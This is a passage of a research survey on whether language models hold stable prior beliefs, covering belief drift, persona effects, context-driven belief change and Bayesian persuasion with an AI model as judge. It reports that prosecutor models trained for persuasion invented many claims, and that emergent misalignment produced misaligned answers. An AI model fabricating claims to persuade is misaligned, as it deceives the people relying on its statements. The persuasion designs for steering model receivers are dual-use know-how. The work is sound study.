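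He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, applied the test to beliefs that change while a model reasons. Six models considered forecasting questions, opinions from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. A separate judge model read the reasoning and scored the belief that each step expressed. He and colleagues then fitted a straight line,

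change in belief = β₁ × belief before + β₀ + error

and called the slope β₁ the Martingale Score. For a martingale it should be zero. When single models reasoned step by step, it was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, system prompt and domain. A belief that began high therefore tended to rise more, or fall less, than one that began low. The average slope per step was about 0.04 for forecasts, 0.10 for forum opinions and 0.09 for papers. Suppose the slope is 0.1 and a belief of 0.5 stays where it is. A belief of 0.8 would then rise to 0.83 after one step and to 0.98 after five, without any new evidence from outside.

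The slope might partly reflect style. If a model opens cautiously and ends firmly, the judge may see growing confidence where only the phrasing has changed. Agreement between judges doesn't settle this, because a human reader would notice the same change of tone. (The scores of two human evaluators did correlate strongly with those of the main judge, GPT-4o.)

A positive slope can also come from a perfect Bayesian whose prior doesn't match the world. Posteriors average to the prior only if the signals arrive as often as the receiver expects. Suppose the judge from the courtroom example moves to a town where half of the defendants are guilty, but keeps her prior of 0.3. The result "g" now arrives in 71 percent of cases, and her posterior averages 0.36. She follows Bayes' rule every time, yet an observer could have predicted that her belief would rise on average. Similarly, a model that starts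 out too cautious should become more confident as it thinks, but it should also become more accurate. On forecasting questions, He and colleagues found worse predictions in the set-ups whose scores were further from zero, which suggests that initial caution is not the whole explanation.

Falck and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by having the model generate the data it then updated on. They averaged over the model's own predictions, so a mismatch between those predictions and the world cannot explain the violations they found.

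Kim and colleagues ran this version of the test on common-sense questions with a fixed list of options, where they could compute the exact probability of each option. The drift in Llama-3.1-8B's first few repeated answers mostly disappeared if the prompt already contained five answers that the model had given independently. Kim and colleagues note that a steady average is necessary for a martingale but not sufficient. The drift leaves a designer with two candidates for the prior, the probability at the first answer and the one after the drift has stopped, even though the model has learned nothing about the question in between.

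Reasoning and tools make a large difference when the prompt states the whole problem. Filbry and colleagues invented proteins whose properties follow known distributions, gave the models a prior and some measurements, and compared their posteriors with the correct ones. One example had four proteins, each with a prior of 0.25. The measurement left two of them possible, with correct posteriors of 0.967 and 0.033. Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, but got both numbers right to three decimals with reasoning.

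A harder version had no exact solution that a model could work out by hand. For one protein, the correct posterior was 0.261, but Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 0.847. It had no way to run a simulation but reasoned as if it had run one. When it could execute code, it wrote a working simulation and gave 0.266.

In these problems the researchers supplied the prior, so the results measure how well a model updates from a given prior, not whether it has one of its own. Filbry and colleagues came closer to testing that with a version of twenty questions. After each answer about a hidden animal, they compared the model's probabilities for the candidate animals with those calculated by Bayes' rule from its separate judgments about each question. The two sets of probabilities soon diverged without reasoning, but with reasoning Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

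### Instances, the Assistant and the weights

Reasoning improves updating, but it also gives instances of a model another way to differ. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate lines of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, without asking for a number. They then continued each line five times with a request for a probability, giving 750 answers per model and domain. Differences between the lines of reasoning accounted for about half of the variance in the answers to any one case.

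Half of the variance may still be a small amount. If the answers about one patient have a standard deviation of 0.1, the lines of reasoning account for a standard deviation of about 0.07. But small differences can make a policy with no margin fail. Suppose the model judge's reasoning puts the probability of guilt at 0.25 half the time and at 0.35 the other half. The average is 0.3, so the prosecutor uses his usual policy. His "g" raises 0.25 to 0.44 and 0.35 to 0.56. The judge convicts only in the second case, so his success rate drops from 60 percent to 30.

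This supports treating the instance as the holder of a prior, as long as its context includes the reasoning it has already written. Filbry and colleagues' results from single conversations also support this view. If the model has not yet reasoned, the same context can lead to several priors, so a designer who measures one prior in a copy of the conversation may find a different one in the original.

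There is some evidence, though weaker, for a prior that belongs to the Assistant in every conversation. Smolin and Wilder could usually predict answers after one line of reasoning from answers after another, though less accurately than from answers that shared the same line. So instances of the same model tend to have similar beliefs about the same case. Their differences might resemble private information if one line of reasoning brings up a relevant fact that another misses. As with the two surveys of the bridge, one could check this by putting both lines of reasoning in both contexts to see whether the answers agree. But private information cannot explain the gap between 35 and 12 percent for Taiwan if the two instances considered the same facts and only the phrasing of the question differed.

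A prior belonging to the weights as a whole would have to appear whichever persona answers. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) come closest to looking for one in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*. They call the distribution that a model reliably produces for a given description an "implicit world prior". They asked nine open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families to distribute probability across 300 American airports as a traveller's possible destinations. Repeated answers from the same model mostly agreed on the most likely airports, and paraphrasing the prompt or reordering the list had modest effects.

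Huang and colleagues measured larger changes with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they move apart:

| What changed | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Adding a description of the traveller | 0.13 |
| The traveller's education | 0.26 |
| Regional airport or large hub | 0.31 |
| The traveller's age | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B or Llama 405B | 0.36 |
| Llama 8B or Llama 70B | 0.47 |
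| Llama 8B or Llama 405B | 0.50 |

Huang and colleagues found that differences between models were mostly larger than the effects of the prompt, so each set of weights does have a stable tendency that shapes these distributions. However, the gap between the two larger Llama models was not clearly bigger than the effect of the traveller's age. The models were also predicting preferences, not facts, and a traveller's age is evidence about where she wants to go, so a model with one fixed prior should change its answer when the age changes. The study therefore cannot show whether different personas would agree about a defendant's guilt.

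The trend with capability is clearest in Smolin and Wilder's study, where the models' consistency broadly followed their place on a general capability index. It is less clear elsewhere. Filbry and colleagues' newer models did very well within one conversation, but across conversations they still broke the rules in most scenarios. Gupta and colleagues found that size had almost no effect on the priors of older models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all far weaker than current systems. In Huang and colleagues' study, the largest Llama model was not a refined version of the middle one, and the two did not name the same five most likely destinations for any of the 20 traveller profiles.

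Greater capability therefore seems to make a model's answers fit together better, without making different models agree. All this evidence comes from models that answered as the Assistant or as a generic expert. More capable models may also play other characters more consistently. Each persona would then have a clearer prior, but the priors of different personas could still differ as much as before.

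## Whether adopting a persona changes what the model treats as true

A model that replies as Aristotle will say that the Sun orbits the Earth. One hypothesis is that the model keeps the same beliefs whichever character it plays, so playing Aristotle changes only what it says. The other is that each persona has its own beliefs, so a model playing Aristotle also reasons and makes choices as if the Earth were the centre of the universe.

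If all personas share one store of beliefs, a designer who wants to know the receiver's prior could measure it once, perhaps by questioning the Assistant, and treat Aristotle's 0.99 as role-play. We would then expect the model playing Aristotle to give up the claim under pressure and not to rely on it when working out something else. If each persona has its own beliefs, the designer has to measure the prior separately for each one, and we would expect Aristotle to defend his claim and draw conclusions from it.

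### Fifteen historical personas

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested whether adopting a persona changes what Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B treat as true. They chose ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five generic types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 false statements that the persona would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the persona would have rejected. Darwin, for example, would have believed that the "luminiferous aether" transmits light waves. Because both sets are false, comparing them separates the persona's beliefs from a general tendency to accept falsehoods.

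The researchers produced the personas in four ways. They described the character in a system prompt, put up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context, or fine-tuned the model on 300 answers in character. In the fourth method, character training, they trained the model to prefer the character's answers to its own and then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself.

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues also studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general, as in Anthropic's experiment with cheating on coding tasks. After they trained Llama on bad medical advice, 6 percent of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned.

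The researchers measured belief in three ways. The first was a truth probe, a simple classifier trained on 1,600 true and false statements. It used the model's internal activity to detect whether the model represented a statement as true, on a scale where 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones. In the challenge test, they wrote the false claim into the model's own earlier reply, then told it that many experts disagreed and asked whether it was sure. In the reasoning test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. For Darwin, this might be whether light could cross a space without aether.

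| Training | Probe shift, Llama | Defends claim, Llama | Reasons from claim, Llama | Probe shift, Qwen | Defends claim, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned role play | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% | 0.04 | 17.3% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% | 0.09 | 41.6% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% | 0.15 | 43% |

Fine-tuned role play mostly fits the hypothesis of a single store. Llama answered questions about its name and life in character 98 percent of the time, but it gave up about six out of seven of the persona's false beliefs when experts challenged them. It defended 65 percent of the persona's true beliefs, so it wasn't simply deferring to the experts. It also often stayed in character while retracting a belief. For example, it could abandon the aether while still speaking as Darwin. System prompts and biographical examples likewise left the probe's readings almost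 unchanged.

Character training is harder to reconcile with a single store of beliefs. After training, Llama defended most of the persona's false beliefs and denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before. It defended only 13.5 percent of the falsehoods the persona would have rejected, so training had not just made it defend any falsehood.

The change under emergent misalignment was broader. The 0.28 is for statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible for them, although the training data was about medicine. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role play points the model at a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes its view of the world. (The persona selection model would instead explain the second case as a change of character.)

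### What the truth probe measures

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that the probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. They trained it on plain factual statements, whereas many of the personas' beliefs are plausible falsehoods. After Llama's role-play training, these beliefs scored 0.43 on average. The training had raised them by only 0.05, so most of that score was apparently there before the persona, which would make sense if the probe responds partly to how plausible a statement sounds. A designer also can't use 0.43 as μ₀, because the scale runs between two average scores and doesn't measure probability.

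The probe shifts in the table aren't strictly comparable either. The 0.12 for character training is the rise in probe score for the persona's beliefs relative to falsehoods the persona would have rejected, measured at layer 30. A probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-format statements at layers 24 to 30 of Llama, but at layer 56 it ranked a true statement above a false one 92 percent of the time. The gap for character training at layer 56 is 0.20, which is probably more reliable.

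The probe read each statement in the user's message, but Sturgeon and colleagues got much the same results when they put the statements in the model's own turn. This addresses another possible objection, because Beckmann and Butlin's experiment suggested that a persona is active only when the model writes.

They trained a second probe to distinguish the falsehoods a persona would have believed from those it would have rejected. It was right 95 percent of the time, and the internal direction it used was almost unrelated to the direction for truth. The model therefore seems to represent what Darwin would have believed separately from what is true. This result fits the first hypothesis, because a single store of facts could include facts about who believed what. But it doesn't show which of the two representations the model uses when it makes a decision as Darwin.

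The results are less clear-cut in long conversations. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar probe on Gemma 3 27B, reading the model's activity as it processed a "yes" or "no" in its own reply. The probe's training data included conversations in which the model had agreed to give opposite answers, so that the probe would not merely track which answer the model was supposed to give.

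They then replayed a conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually describes itself as a god. The probe still sorted answers to basic science questions correctly, but it reversed true and false answers about chakras. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general facts fell only from 99 to 95 percent. In a staged argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings flipped as the model switched sides. Science-fiction stories had much less effect, even one about a model becoming conscious.

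Lampinen and colleagues attribute the flips to role play and not to a change in the model's knowledge or beliefs. The flips are evidence against a lasting change, but they would also occur if each persona had its own beliefs that existed only while it was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues add that they could not verify whether the representations they measured cause the model's answers.

Their findings may be compatible with those of Sturgeon and colleagues, who mostly tested settled questions about science and history. Whether a model is conscious is far more disputed, and the conversations built up a position over several turns. A model may represent well-established facts the same way across characters but represent disputed questions like this one less consistently.

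### Beliefs that change as context accumulates

A model can also change its answers without anyone assigning it a persona. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their positions, had them complete a task and then asked again. In some tasks, two models debated a moral dilemma or whether to answer a risky request, or one tried to persuade the other. In others, which tested positions on policies such as gun control, a model read up to 80,000 words of political writing or did its own research online.

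The researchers measured actions as well as stated beliefs. They either asked the model what it would do or gave it simulated tools, each of which implied a position. For example, they could test whether a model that supported veganism in words would also choose a vegan restaurant. A second model classified each action by the position it reflected.

| Model and task | Stated belief changed | Action changed |
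|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, debate | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, debate | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4, reading | 27.2% | 23.3% |
| Grok 4, online research | 10.8% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5, online research | 1.7% | 9.9% |

GPT-5's 54.7 percent shift in stated beliefs came after ten rounds of debate, and Grok 4's 27.2 percent shift came after it read texts from the opposing side. Actions changed too, but not always by a similar amount. After online research, GPT-5's stated beliefs barely changed, but about one in ten of its actions did. The percentages for beliefs and actions are separate totals, so even when they are close, a model may have changed its stated belief on some questions and its actions on others.

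Stated beliefs and actions also changed at different times when one model tried to persuade another. The receiver's stated beliefs changed in the early rounds, while its actions kept changing as the conversation went on. A designer who asked for the receiver's belief after two rounds and again after ten might get the same answer both times, even though the receiver's actions had changed.

Any receiver that learns can be expected to change its mind after reading an argument, so these results don't by themselves count against a stable prior. A smaller test, in which Geng and colleagues hid the sentences most relevant to each political question, is more troubling. Grok 4's stated beliefs changed in 90 percent of cases after it read the full conservative texts, 87 percent with the 10 most relevant sentences hidden, and 90 percent with 200 hidden. This suggests that the general slant of a text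 affected the answers more than its evidence on the question, much as the sceptic's joke did in the earlier example. But 200 sentences may be a small part of a long book, and the researchers hid those closest in meaning to the question's topic, so some less directly relevant arguments probably remained.

Many of the questions also concern values. Whether to ban single-use plastics depends partly on facts about pollution and partly on how much inconvenience one will accept to reduce it. Reading could change a model's beliefs about pollution or its preferences about inconvenience, and a designer who assumed fixed preferences would mistake a change in preferences for a change in belief. The researchers assigned no personas and did not look at internal representations, so they cannot say whether the models had also drifted away from the Assistant's character.

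### Training on first-person reactions

*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a belief can spread from speech to other behaviour. The study is based on the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a person's core beliefs about herself shape what she notices, how she explains events and whether she tries. It uses three pairs of these beliefs: being worthless or worthy, unlovable or lovable, and incapable or capable.

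They trained ten models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters on roughly 340 short reactions to everyday events for each belief. The reactions seldom named the belief. They measured the effect with a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one for each belief. They counted the reply to which the model gave the highest probability, adjusted for length, as its choice, rather than having it write an answer.

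Before training, the models chose the reply that reflected a given belief 16.7 percent of the time on average, as they would by chance. After training, they chose the reply that reflected the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often on kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how to explain a failure. The effect shrank but did not disappear when the system prompt described the model as a helpful assistant instead of an ordinary person talking to a counsellor.

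Training also affected other tasks. Models trained to believe they were worthless spoke up for their own needs less often than models trained to believe they were worthy. Models trained to believe they were incapable were more likely to answer "I don't know" to factual questions. When this option was not available, they answered about as many questions correctly as models trained to believe they were capable, so a test of knowledge alone would show almost no difference. But on questions that both could answer, the models trained to believe they were incapable gave "I don't know" about three to six times as much probability as the others did.

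A persona's effect on how likely the model is to say "I don't know" doesn't simply follow from its effect on stated confidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, a persona that believes it is worthless lowered stated confidence by 2.4 points on a nine-point scale, and one that believes it is incapable lowered it by 2.3. But the worthless persona raised the probability of "I don't know" by only 2.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for the incapable persona. A designer who used stated confidence to predict when the model would decline to answer would treat the two personas as nearly the same.

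Wu and colleagues then gave models the belief in a prompt instead of training it into the weights. The most effective prompt for each model raised choices of the intended belief by 7 to 21 points. For "I don't know", the difference in percentage points between the incapable and capable versions was:

| Model | Training | One-sentence prompt | Persona description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
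| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.9 | 7.0 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 8.3 |

Prompts reproduced the effects of training in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were two tasks with Qwen3-8B, including this one. On another task, giving up on hard problems, the best prompt had a larger effect than training in all four models. So a persona that exists only in the context can change what a model does, even though historical role play hardly changed the truth probe's readings. This difference may be because a model has learned a great deal about whether the aether exists, but much less about whether the speaker in a given conversation is capable.

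It is less certain that these patterns are beliefs in the sense that persuasion requires, because training may have made some replies more likely in any situation. When Wu and colleagues subtracted the score each reply received after the neutral instruction "Say something", the shift in Llama-3.1-8B fell to 6 points and no longer favoured the trained belief in particular. They also did not test how the models responded to contrary evidence, so the study shows that a persona affects choices but not how a signal would change those choices.

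### The belief that governs the action

In the courtroom example, the verdict depends on the probability that the judge acts on. Suppose the judge is a language model, and a truth probe reads its probability of guilt as 0.3 whichever persona it plays. If a lenient persona acted on a prior of 0.1 instead, a "g" from the prosecutor's usual investigation would raise it only to 0.21, and the judge would acquit everyone. If a harsh persona acted on a prior of 0.6, the usual investigation would secure 60 convictions out of 100 defendants, whereas with no investigation the judge would convict all 100. The prosecutor would be wrong to rely on the probe's reading in either case.

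An inner representation that stays the same across personas therefore helps the designer only if it governs what the personas do. Sturgeon and colleagues found some evidence of a connection in the role-play experiment, where the model more often defended statements with higher probe scores. It defended about 7 percent of statements one standard deviation below the average score and 27 percent of those one standard deviation above it. The relationship is modest, and it was measured at layer 30, where the probe may be less reliable.

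The connection between probe scores and defence is weaker across different kinds of training. In Llama, character training produced slightly more defence than emergent misalignment, despite a smaller probe shift. The misaligned model also defended ordinary factual errors at high rates, although the probe scores for those errors had risen by only 0.01, which would have led a designer to expect the model to admit them. Its 56 percent defence rate is an average over 13 categories of statement, including these errors, and Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that the test partly measures a general refusal to back down.

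Changing a representation and observing the result tests its influence more directly than correlation does. Wu and colleagues found the internal direction along which training had moved a model, then added it to the activity of a model without that training. The largest effects were 30 to 60 percent of those produced by training, so this direction influences which questionnaire replies the model favours. Lampinen and colleagues also changed internal activity before the model answered, and found that the same change could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. A representation that governs the Assistant's choices may not govern another persona's choices in the same way.

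None of the experiments so far measured a persona's prior and then its decision after a signal. Defending a claim or reasoning from it still only produces statements, though these reveal more about what the model treats as true than repeating the claim does. Choosing a tool or declining to answer is closer to a decision, but experiments on these choices often used simulated tools or compared the probabilities of possible replies.

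In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) compared what models expected of personas with how the models behaved when playing them. They used the Trust Game, in which one player receives $10 and decides how much to send to a second player. The amount sent triples, and the second player decides how much to return. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models how traits such as age and openness would affect the amount sent, then had the same models play 50 characters with different traits.

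The median correlation between expected and actual rankings across traits ranged from 0 to 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement), depending on the model and how the researchers asked. In one case, Llama 3.1 70B predicted a ranking of age groups that was the exact reverse of the ranking its own characters produced when they sent money. Explaining the game before asking did not make the predictions more consistent with the characters' behaviour.

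These models are older, and the questions were about groups of people rather than one character's beliefs. Still, the models often could not predict their own role play, so asking a model how it would behave may not be a good substitute for measuring each persona. Telling the models what to believe did not reliably fix the problem either. When Mannekote and colleagues supplied beliefs that differed from the models' own, the characters' actions tended to match the supplied beliefs less well.

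## Which prior an information designer could use

A designer who wants to steer a language model needs either a value for the prior μ₀ or a policy that works without one. Researchers who use language models as receivers in persuasion experiments have already had to choose between the two.

### How existing experiments handle the prior

The simplest approach is to stipulate the prior. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has language models play both sides of classic persuasion problems, such as a professor writing recommendation letters to an employer. The sender and receiver share a prior by assumption, and an algorithm searches for better prompts for each. This method reproduced the results of the standard theory in the classic problems.

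In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) took their cases from the 1674–1913 records of the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They treated each trial as a game in which the prosecution and the court share a prior, and showed the evidence to a language model acting as judge over three rounds. Where the items of evidence were roughly independent, larger models' stated posteriors correlated moderately with the Bayesian ones, and the correlation was weaker for smaller models.

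Cheng and colleagues also told the models to follow other updating rules. One of them, Grether's model, puts exponents on the prior and on the evidence:

posterior of ω ∝ π(s | ω)^β × μ₀(ω)^α

When α is below 1, the receiver underweights the prior. After one signal, a judge with a prior of 0.3, α = 0.5 and β = 1 has the same posterior as a Bayesian whose prior is about 0.40. An observer therefore cannot tell from her verdicts whether she started from the stipulated prior and underweighted it or started from a different one.

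In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used the same trials to train small models as prosecutors. The receiver was either neutral, with an initial belief of 0.5, or stubborn, with an initial belief of 0.1. Before training, Qwen3-8B raised the stubborn receiver's stated probability of conviction by 0.37 on average. After training, it raised it by 0.86, to about 0.96. The prosecutors also invented more than six claims per game after training, compared with about one before.

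By Bayes plausibility, an average posterior of 0.96 means either that the prior of 0.1 was badly wrong about these trials or that the receiver failed to discount what the prosecutor told it. The receiver may have given 0.1 as its opening answer but not used it when updating. Stipulating a prior also doesn't show what a model believes when it isn't given one.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, measured the receiver's starting point. One model argued for a disputed claim, and another, usually Llama-3.1-8B, gave its position on a seven-point scale. The best persuader, DeepSeek-R1, moved the receiver by 0.23 points in one round and 1.27 points in three. Cheng and You estimated the receiver's initial confidence by sampling its answers, and found that gains were generally larger when this confidence was medium to high. They consider this close to what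 the theory predicts. (In the courtroom, the prosecutor's gain rises with the prior until 0.5, where the judge would convict anyway.)

The study used the measured confidence to analyse the results, not to choose a policy, so it does not test whether a designer could rely on that measure. The receivers also differed a great deal in how far they were moved. DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral-7B by 1.48 points in one round, more than six times as far as it moved Llama-3.1-8B. This could reflect different priors, preferences or ways of updating.

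*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lets the two sides have different priors and does not assume that either knows the other's. The persuader conveys its information policy by saying how honest it is. A car dealer, for example, might tell the buyer to assume that if the car is bad, there is an 80 percent chance that he is lying about it. The prosecutor in the courtroom example could describe the policy there in the same way, by giving a 3/7 chance of lying when the defendant is innocent.

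In one condition, the researchers supplied the priors and the receiver's payoffs. In the other, both models had to infer them from the story. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the persuader, receivers accepted the proposal this often:

| Persuader's method | Priors supplied | Priors inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian argument with calculations | 98% | 87% |
| The same argument in everyday language | 83% | 96% |
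| Simple persuasion | 58% | 84% |
| Classical rhetoric | 56% | 86% |

The best Bayesian method beat simple persuasion by 40 percentage points when the researchers supplied the priors, but by only 12 when the models had to infer them. Acceptance rates do not distinguish a correct guess about the receiver's prior from a receiver that agrees easily, and He, Liu and colleagues suspect that their smaller models agree easily. Nothing binds the dealer to his stated rate of lying, so the receiver has to trust that he will keep to it.

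### Asking the Assistant

The easiest way to get a prior is to ask the Assistant for one in a copy of the conversation made before the signal is sent. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) suggest this in *Information Design with Large Language Models* for cases where a language model makes the decision, and call the approximation "essentially exact". They ask for a numerical probability instead of reading one from the next-token distribution, because earlier research found that distribution poorly calibrated on questions of this kind.

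The approximation is exact only if the copy that answers has the same belief as the original that decides, and the original acts on the probability the copy stated. Smolin and Wilder's results suggest that capable models' stated probabilities predict their decisions well, but a change in wording or a new round of reasoning can shift those probabilities.

Even a small error in the prior can have a large effect. Suppose the judge says her prior is 0.3 but acts on 0.28. The prosecutor's usual "g" then raises her belief that the defendant is guilty only to 0.476, so she acquits everyone. He could guard against this by designing for a prior of 0.25, returning "g" for a third of innocent defendants. Any judge whose prior is at least 0.25 would then convict in 53 percent of cases, about 7 percentage points fewer than under the usual design when the judge does act on 0.3.

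The prosecutor could also ask the judge what she would do instead of what she believes. In *Algorithmic Persuasion Through Simulation*, Harris, Immorlica and colleagues (2023) let the sender query a simulator of the receiver a fixed number of times before committing to a policy. If the judge is a language model, a copy of her is a natural simulator. The prosecutor could show copies a "g" from investigations of varying quality and note the quality at which they stop convicting. This gives him the cut-off he needs without separate estimates of her prior and of how much she minds convicting the innocent. He still has to assume that the copies decide as the original will and share the same persona.

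### A known prior that differs from the designer's

If the designer knows which persona will answer, it can measure that persona's prior and keep a different prior of its own. *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) analyses this case. The designer needs only the two priors to convert its own posterior into the receiver's, as *Slow persuasion* (2019) notes for its own model.

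Write μ₀ᴰ and μ₀ᴿ for the priors of the designer and the receiver, and μᴰ and μᴿ for their posteriors after the same signal. Bayes' rule multiplies both priors by the same likelihoods, so

μᴿ(ω) = μᴰ(ω) · r(ω) / Σ μᴰ(ω′) · r(ω′)

where r(ω) = μ₀ᴿ(ω) / μ₀ᴰ(ω) and the sum runs over all states ω′.

Suppose the prosecutor's prior is 0.3 and the judge's is 0.2. Then r is 2/3 for guilt and 8/7 for innocence. To bring her to 0.5, he needs a signal that takes his own belief to about 0.632:

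(0.632 × 2/3) / (0.632 × 2/3 + 0.368 × 8/7) = 0.5

An investigation that returns "g" for every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent does this. The same method gives the best policy for judges with other priors. The table assumes that the prosecutor's 0.3 is the true rate of guilt:

| Judge's prior | Innocent defendants who get a "g" | Convictions per 100 defendants | Correct verdicts per 100 |
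|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11% | 37.8 | 92.2 |
| 0.2 | 25% | 47.5 | 82.5 |
| 0.3 | 43% | 60 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 67% | 76.7 | 53.3 |

A judge who ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everyone would be right in 70 cases. The judge who underestimates guilt is right more often, because the prosecutor has to give her a more informative investigation, while the judge who overestimates it is right less often. *Changing Simplistic Worldviews* (2024) finds the same pattern in a model of receivers who misunderstand how two issues are connected. A receiver who overestimates how likely it is that both parties want the same action is easier to persuade, and the sender can mislead him more often.

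Different priors also affect whether persuasion is worthwhile. Suppose the prosecutor's reward is the probability the judge assigns to guilt. With a common prior of 0.3, no policy can raise the judge's average belief. If the prosecutor's prior is still 0.3 but the judge's is 0.2, he expects full disclosure to raise her average belief to 0.3. If hers is 0.4, he expects full disclosure to lower it to 0.3, so he prefers to reveal nothing. *Information Validates the Prior* (2020) generalises this preference for less information when the receiver is already favourable, under conditions on how the priors and signals are ordered. Alonso and Câmara give conditions under which the designer gains from persuasion for almost every pair of priors, even if it would gain nothing under a common prior.

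This option fits a persona that comes from an instruction such as "you are a lenient judge", because the two parties then simply disagree. It does not fit a judge who puts the chance of guilt at 0.2 because her context contains an alibi that the prosecutor has not seen. If they share a prior and the alibi is sound evidence, the true chance of guilt in such cases is 0.2, and the prosecutor should expect the "quarter of the innocent" policy to convict 40 percent of these defendants, not 47.5 percent.

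The designer must therefore know the persona, its prior and why that prior differs, and the model must still be using that persona when it receives the signal. The designer cannot persuade a persona that assigns guilt a probability of exactly zero, because no evidence can raise that probability.

### Personas as types of receiver

The designer will often know which personas might answer, but not which one will. Economists model this by giving the receiver a private type drawn from a known distribution. In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) study such a receiver choosing between two actions.

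An information designer can treat a persona with a different prior as a type. With two states, a judge who has a prior of 0.2 and convicts when the probability of guilt reaches 0.5 gives the same verdicts as a judge who shares the prosecutor's prior of 0.3 but convicts only at 0.632. The designer can therefore attribute the difference to the judge's threshold and keep a common prior in the calculation.

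Suppose some conversations produce a judge with a prior of 0.3 and the rest produce one with 0.2. The prosecutor has to use one investigation for both:

| Innocent defendants who get a "g" | Convicted by the 0.3 judge | Convicted by the 0.2 judge | Average if each judge is equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/7 | 60% | 0% | 30% |
| 1/4 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| None | 30% | 30% | 30% |

The bold policy (3/7) never persuades the judge with a prior of 0.2, whose belief in guilt rises only to 0.368 after a "g". The cautious policy (1/4) persuades both judges. If a share p of judges have a prior of 0.3, the bold policy is better only when 0.6p is more than 0.475, so p must be above about 79 percent. Adding a third possible result that only the 0.3 judge would act on does not help, because guilty defendants who get this weaker result can't also support the stronger one.

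The prosecutor would not do better by asking each judge for her type and adapting the investigation. If he promised the bold investigation to judges at 0.3 and the cautious one to judges at 0.2, a judge at 0.3 would claim to be at 0.2, because she gets 82.5 verdicts right out of 100 under the cautious investigation and only 70 under the bold one. Kolotilin and colleagues prove more generally that, with two actions and payoffs that are linear in the state, a single investigation for everyone can achieve anything a designer could achieve by asking for types. They show in a supplement that asking can achieve more when the receiver has more than two actions.

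They also find a simple policy for many populations. If the distribution of types is log-concave (which implies a single peak, as in a bell curve), the designer should reveal the state when it is below some threshold and conceal it when it is above. Personas that cluster around two separate priors would not meet this condition.

A language model differs from a human receiver because the designer may be able to read its system prompt. If so, the model's type is no longer private, and the designer can choose the best policy for each judge. A model judge might also report its prior honestly even when lying would get it better information, though a designer should check this before relying on it.

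Without such access, the designer needs a list of the personas, the prior of each and the share of conversations in which each one answers. That share depends on who uses the model and for what, so it may change even if the weights do not. A designer who is uncertain of the share can prepare for the least favourable mix, as in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Receiver Preferences* (2021). If a prosecutor knows only that between 60 and 90 percent of judges hold a prior of 0.3, the bold policy could give him a conviction rate as low as 36 percent, so he should use the cautious one. If he knew that the share was at least 80 percent, the bold policy would guarantee him 48 percent.

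### A set of possible priors

The designer may know only that the receiver's prior lies in a set, and prepare for the worst prior in it, as in Kosterina's model. In her example, a drug company knows only that the regulator assigns at least a certain probability to the drug being safe enough.

In the courtroom, the judge with the lowest prior is the hardest to persuade, so the prosecutor designs for her. If he knows that the prior is at least m, and m is below 0.5, he can guarantee convictions in a share

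0.3 + 0.7 × m / (1 − m)

of cases. This is 47.5 percent for m = 0.2 and 37.8 percent for m = 0.1. As m approaches zero, it falls to 30 percent, which is what he would get by revealing the truth about every defendant. He needs no information about how common each prior is. But the wider the range of personas he allows for, the less his policy differs from simple disclosure.

Some models, including the one in *An axiomatic model of robust Bayesian persuasion* (2026), also assume that an indifferent receiver takes the action the sender likes least. A judge who puts the probability of guilt at exactly 0.5 would then acquit, so the prosecutor would have to return "g" for slightly fewer than a quarter of innocent defendants. This assumption seems a sensible precaution with a language model, whose choice when indifferent may depend on chance or on the order of the options.

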